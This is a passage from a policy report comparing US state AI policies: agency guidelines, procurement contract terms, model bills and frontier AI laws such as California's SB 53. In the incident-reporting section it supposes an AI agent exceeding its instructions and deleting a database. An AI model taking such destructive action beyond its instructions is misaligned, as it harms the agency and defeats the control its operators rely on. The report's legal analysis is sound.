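Three of the six states in the table cite the NIST AI RMF. WaTech bases its principles on it, Kentucky links to it at the end, and Alabama describes its whole policy as based on it. Alabama also lists four other federal sources but no state ones. One of the four is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked after Alabama had approved its policy but before the policy took effect. The list suggests that Alabama's text came from federal sources, but several of its prohibitions first appeared in Kansas.

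Alabama also tried to make the framework binding. Agencies that use generative AI must periodically attest that they still meet "the regulations and guidelines stated within the NIST AI RMF". But the framework is voluntary and contains no regulations, so an official could honestly sign the statement without knowing what it committed the agency to. Alabama's review clause asks employees to check each piece of AI output for qualities such as robustness and explainability. These appear to come from NIST's list of the qualities of a trustworthy AI system, and an employee can't judge whether a system is robust from one memo it drafted.

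The NIST framework has had less influence on schools. No framework written specifically for AI appears in more than eight of the 36 documents that Memon and colleagues examined. Alabama is again an exception, because its template for school districts includes a register of AI systems "not in compliance with the NIST framework". The template also asks for the names of the people responsible for each risk, which most school guidance does not do.

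### Scoring the clauses

| Clause | State | Score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees should label official AI content | Washington | 2 | Anyone who *must* do it; a consequence |
| Agencies must periodically attest to the NIST framework | Alabama | 2 | A date or usable standard; a consequence |
| Knowledgeable people must review AI output | Kansas (2023), Arizona | 2 | A way to check; a consequence |
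| Agencies must submit AI output to human review | Kentucky | 3 | A way to check |
| Agencies must get written approval for free AI tools | Iowa | 3 | A consequence |
| Agencies must review their uses of AI every year | Kansas (2026) | 3 | A consequence |
| Users must add a disclaimer whenever they use AI | Kentucky | 4 | |
| Agencies must keep records of prompts, responses and reviews | Georgia | 4 | |

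Kansas's review sentence is the most widely copied clause and one of the weakest. It names a reviewer and four things to look for but requires no record, so an auditor can't tell a careful check from a glance. The City of Seattle has fixed this by requiring departments to document how they carried out each review process and to keep the documentation. Washington's 2023 guidelines, which drew on the City of Seattle's earlier *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), only recommend describing the review. Georgia has a requirement similar to Seattle's. Under the Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use*, agencies must keep audit trails that include the reviews or risk losing access to the tools.

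Arizona's approval rule is harder to score. An agency needs written authorization before it deploys a generative AI system, which is easy to verify. The policy specifies no consequence for an agency that goes ahead without it, so on a strict reading the clause scores three. But the state's technology office may be able to block the system, which would make a further penalty unnecessary. Arizona's training rule works similarly, since employees can't get access to AI tools until they complete the state's course.

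Kentucky's two scores depend on a section that it did not copy from Kansas. Under that section, breaking the policy may lead to discipline "up to and including dismissal", and the technology office can charge agencies for repairing the damage. This is probably standard language in the office's policies, since it has little to do with AI, but it attaches a consequence to every duty in the document, including those that had none in Kansas. A clause copied without a penalty can therefore become enforceable in a state with strong rules for its own workforce.

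According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), an Arkansas law, HB 1958, requires every public entity to adopt an AI policy, train its employees and set up disciplinary procedures for violations. A human must always make the final decision. Each entity drafts its own policy, so hundreds of local offices in Arkansas have a reason to look for a template.

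## Procurement rules and standard contract terms

Guidelines govern how a state's employees use AI, but a contract also binds the vendor, even if no statute regulates the product. Agencies can usually set contract terms without new legislation.

### From the request for bids to the remedy

State agencies buy AI in three ways, according to Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. They can invite companies to compete for a contract, use an exemption (for an emergency, say, or a product with only one supplier), or join a contract that another state has already negotiated. Competition gives a state the most chances to set conditions. California has rules on generative AI for most of the steps, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement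 Requirements* (2025) and an early version of its contract terms, *Generative AI ITGP*:

1. The agency publishes a request for bids with fixed wording on generative AI.
2. Bidders must notify the state in writing if they plan to supply generative AI, or to use it in a way that "materially impacts" a state system, the state's risk or the work under the contract. The state may disqualify a bidder that stays silent.
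3. The agency's chief information officer carries out a risk assessment.
4. The state may reject the bid or add extra terms, called special provisions. The extra terms are compulsory for moderate- and high-risk systems.
5. During the contract, the vendor must report any generative AI that it adds.
6. If it fails to do so and the effect is material, the state may treat the failure as a breach, add the special provisions at no cost, or end the contract.

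The risk assessment is based on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. For a low-risk system, the agency describes the problem and the alternatives it considered, according to Fox Rothschild's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* (2024). For a riskier system, it must also record the type of model and how users will learn they are dealing with AI.

The contract binds only the company that signs it, which is often not the developer of the underlying model. New terms also spread slowly because existing contracts run for years. Kim and Kesari analyzed a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts from the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center and found an average contract length of seven years. California's current terms cover only contracts and requests for bids from February 20, 2025 onward, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated General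 Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms*.

### The GovAI Coalition's templates

The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, began when vendors hesitated to answer San José's questions about privacy and data use. Other governments had the same problem, so the city brought together about 50 agencies in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. In March 2024 the group released templates and invited policymakers to "borrow, edit, and adopt" them. By June 2026 it had members in 900 agencies.

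Vendors fill in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which covers the system's purpose, the type of model, the training data and whether the vendor obtained all of it legally, the test data, and the system's current performance scores. Vendors must also describe the system's biases, the conditions in which it works badly, and whether customers can refuse an update. Six other questions cover monitoring, managing bias, independent studies, complaints, accessibility and the company's own AI strategy.

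Many vendors leave out the information a buyer most needs. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets from 1 to 3. Sixteen got the top score on intended use, but 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a metric.

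Interviews with vendors and officials suggested several reasons. Vendors worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests. Some treated the form as advertising, since the coalition keeps completed sheets in a searchable registry. Companies that had built products on another developer's model often couldn't describe its training data because that developer had never told them what it was.

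Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition's leaders, conclude that the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but not a good basis for certifying a product. Kim and Kesari want states to require a fact sheet before awarding or renewing a contract. States could then reject answers that contain no numbers, but a small software company still wouldn't have access to OpenAI's training data.

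The coalition also offers a vendor agreement, a template of contract clauses for AI. A contract between the city of Everett, Washington, and the company Govstream contains AI clauses, though it isn't clear whether Everett used the coalition's text. Govstream must investigate a suspected "AI incident" at the city's request and promptly report what it finds. The contract defines such incidents to cover harm and near-harm, including false information and misuse of the system.

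There is little data on which states use these templates. The GovAI Coalition (2025) reported that members had based AI policies on its templates and shared more than 100 contracts, but it did not say how many states require the FactSheet or use the vendor agreement. Kuehnert and colleagues reported that more than 300 public organizations used the FactSheet, but the sheets they studied were for systems sold to local governments.

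Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics has its own form, the *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*. For each item, such as known limitations or performance results, an official records whether the vendor provided it and whether it is adequate. If the documentation is insufficient, the official has to request more before proceeding. The form is stricter than the FactSheet because a state official has to judge the vendor's answers.

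### California's terms in Washington

The best-documented borrowing between states is Washington's use of California's terms. California issued purchasing guidelines in March 2024, following Governor Newsom's 2023 order. They cover both "intentional" purchases of generative AI and "incidental" ones, where it comes built into another product. Vendors also had to fill in a form, reproduced in the California Energy Commission's *GenAI Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), and could lose the contract if they left out the information. According to Industry Insider, officials told vendors that they would not use the form to disqualify anyone, so it seems vendors risked losing the contract only if they withheld information.

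WaTech's *Initial procurement guidelines for public sector procurement, deployment, and monitoring* (2024) list the guidelines and the form among their sources. The first five of the 21 questions in Washington's sample questionnaire follow the form's first five fields in order. Both states tell vendors to "list ALL model names/owners for the solution or offering".

The Washington Department of Enterprise Services' *Generative AI Contract Clauses* (2025) shares long passages with the early version of California's terms, California's special provisions, and a California contract amendment that appears in Carahsoft's *Amendment to Participating Addendum 4*.

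| Subject | California | Washington | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI added during the contract | Vendor must report it in writing and complete the form | Same duty, with 27 consecutive words in common | Form dropped |
| Unapproved AI | Vendor must stop using it "at the direction of the State" | Vendor must stop using it until the agency approves | Stricter |
| Fair and safe design | Vendor "shall ensure" it, and is liable for harmful false output | "Shall ensure", "take reasonable steps", or describe its risk management on request | Softer options; liability dropped |
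| Training on state data | No non-public data without written permission | Options range from a ban on all state data to an instruction to train on it | Stricter or looser |
| Quality of training data | Vendor must measure and share it; the state may audit | Vendor must measure and share it on request | Audit right dropped |

Washington partly makes up for the lost audit right with a separate clause giving agencies access to training data, algorithms and logs. It also has a clause on regular testing that California's special provisions lack.

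Washington's contract terms show signs of copying from California's. Washington's intellectual property clause contains "Subject to Section 11", as California's does, but Washington's document has no numbered sections. Its clause on who may use prompts resembles one in an earlier California draft, the California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions*. The version California adopted, the California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), omits that wording. Vendors may have objected to it, since California had invited them to comment on its drafts.

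California has also narrowed its disclosure rule. In 2024, vendors had to report any generative AI in a product. Since February 2025, they have had to report only AI that they supply as a deliverable or that has a material effect. The state has also abolished the disclosure form, though its corrections department was still revising its own version in October 2025. Washington's clauses still include California's broader 2024 rule and require the model's name and owner. Kansas's ban on using AI text verbatim is another case in which copied language remained in force after the original was dropped.

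The two states treat the same wording very differently. California allows no changes to its standard terms without the state's approval, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*. Washington's agencies may use, rewrite or ignore their state's terms. Washington's guidelines also require vendors of high-risk systems to certify that they have an AI governance program consistent with the NIST AI RMF. But the guidelines describe their contents as best practices, and under WaTech's later AI policy, agencies need only "consider" them.

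Federal purchasing memos have influenced states less than NIST's framework has. Kim and Kesari recommend that states adapt Memorandum M-25-21, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, but Washington State based its guidelines on the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Colorado's technology office bases its risk assessment for every use of generative AI on the NIST framework.

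### Scoring the terms

The same clause can score a point higher on the test for operative requirements in a contract than in a guideline, because contract law provides remedies for breach. The scores below for contract clauses apply only if the agency includes those clauses in its contracts.

| Subject | Requirement | Score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing evidence | Vendor tests yearly for inaccuracy and bias and sends a summary (Washington) | 4 | |
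| Testing evidence | Vendor reports its performance scores (GovAI FactSheet) | 2 | A standard for the answer; a consequence |
| Incident notice | Vendor investigates on request and "promptly" reports (Everett) | 3 | A deadline |
| State data | No training on non-public data without written permission (California) | 4 | |
| Audit rights | Vendor shares training data on request (California, higher-risk systems) | 4 | |
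| Safe design | Vendor ensures that the AI avoids "dangerous" impact (California, Washington) | 3 | A way to check |
| Risk management | High-risk vendors certify a program consistent with NIST's framework (Washington's guidelines) | 2 | A usable standard; a consequence |

A testing clause like Washington's might have exposed errors in Michigan's unemployment fraud detection system sooner. The system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, neither its contract nor the contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits. Under Washington's clause, however, the vendor does its own testing and sends only a summary.

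A perfect score can also hide a requirement that a vendor can't meet. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model can't hand over training data it has never seen. If a contract requires that data, the company can refuse to sign, sign anyway, or persuade the state to delete the clause. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

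The biggest gap is in incident reporting. Neither Washington's AI clauses nor California's special provisions specifically require vendors to report AI incidents. The California Department of General Services' standard technology terms, *Information Technology General Provisions Non-Cloud Goods & Services* (2025), define a "security incident" as "an actual or suspected data breach". If an AI agent exceeded its instructions and deleted a database, the deletion might not meet that definition if no data got out.

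### California's 2026 contract order

Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026. The order gives two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors, which the state "may" then add to its contracting process, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Vendors would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against misuse. Pillsbury quotes the order as listing three concerns: illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, models with harmful bias, and violations of civil rights, including unlawful surveillance.

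Officials must also recommend ways to exclude contractors that a court has found to have "unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties", according to Industry Insider. If the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk and California's chief information security officer finds the label improper, agencies will get guidance on how to keep buying from that company.

The order set July 28, 2026 as the deadline for recommendations. Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* predicted that the order's standards would begin controlling access to California's economy on that date, and called the order faster than legislation. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts, though it covers vendors nationwide that want to sell to California agencies.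 The order's deadline for officials scores three on the test, but the vendors' duty can't score well until the wording of the certifications is settled.

Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* adds that opponents may challenge the requirements as "onerous" under President Trump's order against state AI laws. It is unclear whether any other state has followed California. In the spring, other states could copy little besides the idea because the certifications did not yet exist.

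### The model underneath the product

Almost all of these terms concern privacy, bias, accuracy or ownership in the product the state is buying. Question 15 of Washington's sample questionnaire comes closest to addressing the safety of the underlying frontier model. Vendors must state whether anyone has tested the system for misuse, including "offensive cyber capabilities", and what the results were. Agencies don't have to use the questionnaire, and no answer disqualifies a vendor. California's 2026 order also deals with misuse, but its listed examples don't include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

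None of the templates requires evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon, that its developer protects it from theft, or that people can keep it under control. This is reasonable for most purchases. A city that wants software to review building permits needs to know how often the software misreads a plan, and the vendor probably didn't run the model developer's safety tests. A state that buys an assistant directly from a frontier developer could ask for much more, because the developer has the test results.

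California's old form required the model's name, version and owner. That basic field may have been the most useful one here, because a state can't look up the safety record of a model it can't identify. Washington still has wording that requires these details.

### Does buying together help?

Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the contracts in the 2023 dataset came through NASPO ValuePoint, a program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One lead state negotiates a contract, and dozens of others can then join it. This saves small states the cost of negotiating and can increase their bargaining power. A few large companies, such as Deloitte and Accenture, sell to many governments, so a clause they accept once could appear in many agencies' contracts.

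But states that share a contract also share its omissions. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, which initiated many of the NASPO agreements. Of these provisions, 77% were legal boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. The last figure comes to about 90 provisions, fewer than one for every two contracts. The boilerplate includes clauses that a court can enforce, such as indemnification, but little of the text addresses problems particular to AI.

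The objection to pooling is that vendors offer standard terms and small states accept them. The contract counts fit this account but don't prove it, since a lead state may never have asked for better terms. The FactSheet partly tests whether collective pressure works. Hundreds of agencies backed the same questions, and vendors still left out most of the difficult answers. But answering was voluntary, and the coalition mainly checked whether the forms were complete, so vendors risked little by answering vaguely. A lead state that refused to sign without test results would put much more pressure on vendors, and states that joined its contract would get the same clause without negotiating for it.

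## AI bills built on templates

Unlike contract terms, statutes can bind companies that never sell to the state, so companies and advocacy groups have good reason to draft bills themselves. Three model bills on AI were in circulation by late 2024. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit, wrote the *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023). ALEC, a pro-business group that has supplied conservative templates for decades, wrote the *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act*. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees, wrote the third and marked it confidential, but The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* made it public in March 2024.

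### Matching 1,804 bills against three templates

Pham and colleagues compared these templates with 1,804 bills (1,564 state and 240 federal) introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. A match required at least ten similar sentences.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
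| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

These 25 matches make up at most 1.4% of the bills. But about 30% of the bills mainly set up task forces, and many others dealt with deepfakes or schools, so most sponsors did not need a template about automated decisions. The 319 bills that regulate AI systems in high-risk areas are a fairer comparison. If all 21 Workday and Lawyers' Committee matches are among those bills, the matches make up about 7% of the group.

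Some of the matches are probably not copies. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released its text in December 2023, yet four matching bills date from that year. The study used each bill's latest version, so it may have picked up later amendments, or the bills and the template may share a source. The Lawyers' Committee says it took ideas from several existing proposals, including California's AB 331, and modified a federal privacy bill. ALEC finalized its model in August 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year, so the two matches from 2024 probably came first. According to ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit*, Utah's SB 149 inspired the model, so the Utah match may well be the original.

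Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that press coverage and opposition from advocates may explain part of the drop. The short data period for 2025 can't fully explain it, because Lawyers' Committee matches rose over the same months. Sponsors may also have switched to wording from Connecticut's and Colorado's bills, which the study did not use as templates. With numbers this small, two or three more bills would have erased most of the drop.

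Pham and colleagues found matches in six states, but CWA's *Model legislation on AI in the workplace* (2026), a competing template from the Communications Workers of America, lists "Workday bills" in at least 11. The union took its list from a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which may have defined copying more loosely and included bills that follow Workday's approach in different words.

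### Why another study finds little copying

Eunji Emily Kim's 2025 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with one another. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing a bill in their own state in a later session or filing near-duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states often used similar rhetoric but seldom shared text across sessions. Kim's conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, found that most of the text shared between states consists of definitions.

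This is compatible with the template study, since a template can influence a well-known group of bills and barely affect the overall figures. The nine Workday matches form 32 pairs of bills from different states, while the 1,564 state bills in the sample form about 1.2 million pairs. Even if all 32 pairs shared long passages, they would make up only about one in 38,000 pairs in the sample.

Each approach can also miss copying. Pham and colleagues could find copies of only the three templates they already had. Their ten-sentence minimum excludes a bill that borrows a single duty, and a short bill may not have ten long sentences. They also cut the 245 longest bills down to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23% of the words on average, so they could easily have removed a copied penalty section. Kim's method doesn't require knowing the template in advance, but the dissertation covers fewer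 than half as many state bills over a much longer period.

The most disputed sentence in Workday's template is a definition, so Kim's finding about definitions may be less reassuring than it sounds to people worried about companies writing the law.

### A weak template and a strong one

A bill on automated decisions has to specify how much software must influence a decision before the law applies. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) describes a range of tests. The broadest covers software that facilitates a decision. A narrower test requires the software to be a "substantial factor", and the narrowest requires it to be a "controlling factor".

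Suppose a company's software scores 500 job applicants, and a manager interviews the top 20 and hires one. The software facilitated the decision. It was also a substantial factor under the test Colorado later adopted, because it helped with the decision and could have changed the outcome. But the company could argue that the manager controlled the decision, even though 480 applicants missed out on an interview because of their scores.

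Workday's template has the narrowest test, applying only to tools "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to" be the controlling factor in a decision about something like a job or a loan. Scherer (2024) told Washington legislators in *Written Testimony Against WA HB 1951* that a similar clause would let companies easily avoid the law. The template requires no independent audit, so an outsider would struggle to disprove a company's claim that a human was in control.

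Workday told The Record that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those where an informed person uses its output and remains accountable. Rice and colleagues explain that companies worry a test based on facilitating decisions could cover spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil rights groups worry that a company could avoid a "controlling factor" test by having someone rubber-stamp the software's choices, and neither side is satisfied with a "substantial factor" test.

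| | Workday template | Lawyers' Committee template |
|---|---|---|
| AI it covers | Tools meant to be the "controlling factor" | Tools that make or facilitate a decision, among others |
| Who assesses the AI | The company | An independent auditor, if harm is plausible |
| Suits by individuals | None | Three times the damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The Lawyers' Committee's model bill would also ban discriminatory algorithms, including those that unintentionally put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Auditors would evaluate an algorithm before its release and again every year, and the company would have 30 days to send each report to the Federal Trade Commission. A state attorney general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of the company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Workday's revenue in fiscal 2023 was $6.2 billion, and 4% of that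 is about $248 million.

The audit clause scores four on the test for operative requirements, but the company itself must first decide whether harm is plausible, and it needs an auditor only if it is. The template defines harm as any adverse effect that isn't trivial, so a company that screens job applicants would find it hard to claim that harm was implausible. The Lawyers' Committee wrote its text for Congress, so a state that copied it would have to replace the Federal Trade Commission with an agency of its own.

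The rival templates are both linked to an earlier bill, California's AB 331. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Decision Tools Act*, which uses the "controlling factor" test, shares 27 consecutive words with the Lawyers' Committee text. Both require a governance program with "reasonable administrative and technical safeguards to map, measure, manage, and govern" foreseeable risks. Those four verbs are the functions of the NIST AI RMF. AB 331 is a plausible source for the sentence, since it introduced the "controlling factor" test in 2023 and the Lawyers' Committee lists it as an influence. A bill derived from AB 331 could therefore match both templates in the study by Pham and colleagues even if its sponsor had read neither.

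The Illinois bill also combines a narrow definition with strong duties. It bans algorithmic discrimination and lets people sue over it from 2027. A company that uses a covered tool must send its impact assessment to the state within 60 days of completing it. The fine for failing to do so is up to $10,000 per violation, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. This reporting requirement scores four, the same as the Lawyers' Committee's audit. However, a company whose tool falls outside the definition has no obligations to the state under the bill.

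ALEC's template mostly regulates the government. It creates an office to look for rules that hold back AI, and companies that join a "Learning Laboratory" can negotiate temporary relief such as reduced fines. According to the summary, state agencies will inventory the AI they use, but the clause provides only that each agency "may" compile an inventory, even though the next clause lists in detail what it "shall include". The inventory clause scores two, because no agency has to act or faces a consequence for not acting. Companies in the laboratory have a firmer duty, because they must immediately report any incident that harms consumers or risk removal from the program. But they join voluntarily, and the act expires after a year unless the state renews it.

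### Connecticut's bill and the multistate group

The bills that drew the most attention came from a network of legislators rather than from a single company or advocacy group. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, had sponsored a data privacy law that many states copied. In May 2023 he announced plans for a multistate working group on AI, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. The group began with more than 60 legislators and had over 200, from at least 45 states, by October 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) convened the group but had stopped coordinating it by February 2025.

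In *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, an open letter on the website of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, members promised to draft their own model legislation by early January 2025. They added that a draft by some members would not mean the rest endorsed it. The signatories included Maroney, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 331.

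The group also gave companies access to many legislatures at once. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to it on March 1, 2024. Maroney told The Record that he had considered Workday's proposals after the company sent him its model. His bill, SB 2, then included key language that matched the model almost word for word. A network like this makes it hard to tell whether a state copied from another state or from a company's template, because the same sentence can come from either.

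Connecticut's SB 2 required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also introduced the "substantial factor" test, which Rice and colleagues trace from SB 2 to Colorado's SB 24-205. The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Colorado's version became law when Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024.

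| Bill | AI's role in the decision | Duty to prevent discrimination | Other main duties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | "Substantial factor" | Yes | Risk programs, impact assessments, notice | No House vote |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | "Substantial factor" | Yes | Risk programs, impact assessments, notice | Signed, but never took effect |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | "Principal basis" | Yes | Risk programs, impact assessments, notice | Vetoed |
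| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | "Materially influence" | No | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under Colorado's 2024 act, the attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to JD Supra. The act's duty of reasonable care scores three on the test for operative requirements, since an auditor can't measure reasonable care directly. The act dealt with this partly by requiring courts to presume that a company had used reasonable care if it met the act's more specific requirements. One of these was a yearly impact assessment, which scores four.

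Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in early 2025. The bill kept the duty of care but weakened other provisions. It applied only when AI was the "principal basis" for a decision, and it capped penalties at $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful violations. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it anyway. His concerns about innovation resembled those Polis raised when he signed Colorado's act, according to Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025). Youngkin is a Republican, while Polis and Lamont are Democrats, so the resistance came from both parties.

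Polis had asked legislators to amend the act before it took effect, and they spent two years trying. They first postponed it from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026. On May 14, weeks before the new start date, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original, also sponsored the replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

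The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes a shift from governance programs and impact assessments to individual rights. People will be able to learn that a company used an automated tool, get an explanation if the decision goes against them, correct their data and ask for a meaningful human review. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

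Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act is weaker, but compliance is easier to check in one respect. A rejected applicant can tell whether an explanation arrived, whereas proving that a company had failed to take reasonable care would have required a lawsuit by the attorney general. The 2024 act would have made companies look for bias before anyone complained, and the replacement drops that duty. The new rights mostly help one person at a time, and someone who receives a plausible explanation may never discover that the software unfairly rejects a whole group.

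### The NIST framework as a legal defense

Legislators have also made compliance with the NIST AI RMF part of a legal defense. Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect, would have let a company accused of a violation defend itself by proving that it had found and fixed the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. The company would also have had to prove that it complied with the latest version of the NIST framework or a recognized equivalent.

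Texas passed an AI law, HB 149, in June 2025. An earlier draft resembled Colorado's act, with a duty of care for high-risk systems. The final version bans a short list of intentional acts, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. The law also protects a company that discovers a violation through feedback, adversarial testing, or an internal review, or by following a state agency's guidelines. A company relying on an internal review must substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

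Three of those four routes appear in the same order in Colorado's act, which suggests that Texas borrowed the defense, directly or through a shared draft. The Texas sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, had appeared with Maroney, Rodriguez and Virginia's Michelle Maldonado at a forum on AI regulation in April 2024. Texas dropped the duty of care but kept the defense. The defense fits the new law badly because a company reviewing its hiring software may find accidental bias, but would rarely discover that it had meant to discriminate.

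There is a reasonable case for such a defense. It rewards companies for testing their systems and fixing what they find, and a small company can follow a published framework more easily than it can guess what a court will consider reasonable. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* objected to overly broad defenses in comments on the Texas, Connecticut and multistate drafts. The main difficulty is defining compliance, because a court would have to decide how many of the NIST framework's 72 outcomes a company needed to achieve, and how well.

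Neither state's defense requires a company to follow the NIST framework, so it would score zero as a duty, though it could still influence what companies do. The defense also ties state law to a federal document, because both laws refer to the framework's newest version. If NIST removes a recommendation, a company in Texas could ignore that recommendation and keep its protection, even though the Texas legislature never voted on the change.

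### What became law

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, followed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and counted 136 that became law. Only a handful placed a broad mandate on companies that develop or use AI. Most dealt with deepfakes, fraud or the government's own use of AI, or imposed no mandate. No other state passed a law like Colorado's in 2025, and MultiState thinks Colorado's difficulties with its law were one reason. If so, other legislatures were learning from the politics of Colorado's law before it had any results.

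Bills aimed at industry were also becoming narrower. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) describes a move in 2025 from sweeping frameworks toward transparency rules. Templates for stronger laws were still available, and matches with the Lawyers' Committee text were increasing, but a sponsor alone cannot pass a bill. Kim found that bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors and if the sponsor's party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. Counting copied bills therefore overstates how far a template has changed the law.

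No other jurisdiction has adopted New York City's law on AI in hiring as a model, and few employers complied with it, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026).

Connecticut passed a law on AI in employment two years after SB 2 failed. Governor Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. The law uses the "substantial factor" test that Colorado had borrowed from Connecticut and then abandoned. From October 2027, employers whose tools meet the test must tell applicants and employees in advance which tool they use, what it is for and where its data come from. Since October 2026, employers accused of discrimination have not been able to cite AI's involvement as a defense.

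## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Legislators introduce few bills on frontier models, but an unusually large share have become law. In 2025, they made up 2.9% of the state AI bills that Gluck and colleagues sorted by subject, or about seven bills, judging by the percentages in their chart. Two reached a governor that year, in California and New York, according to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, and both became law. Illinois enacted a third law in July 2026. All three derive from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

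### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a frontier model down completely before they began to train it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill would also have required a yearly audit by independent assessors and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics objected that a full shutdown was technically infeasible and that requiring it would hold back open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

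When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). He then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, sought to implement the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047.

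SB 53's heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, with basic facts such as its intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

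SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on the most powerful models and its requirements for safety plans and incident reports. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training and the audit requirement, and it gave companies five times as long to report most incidents. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature change them.

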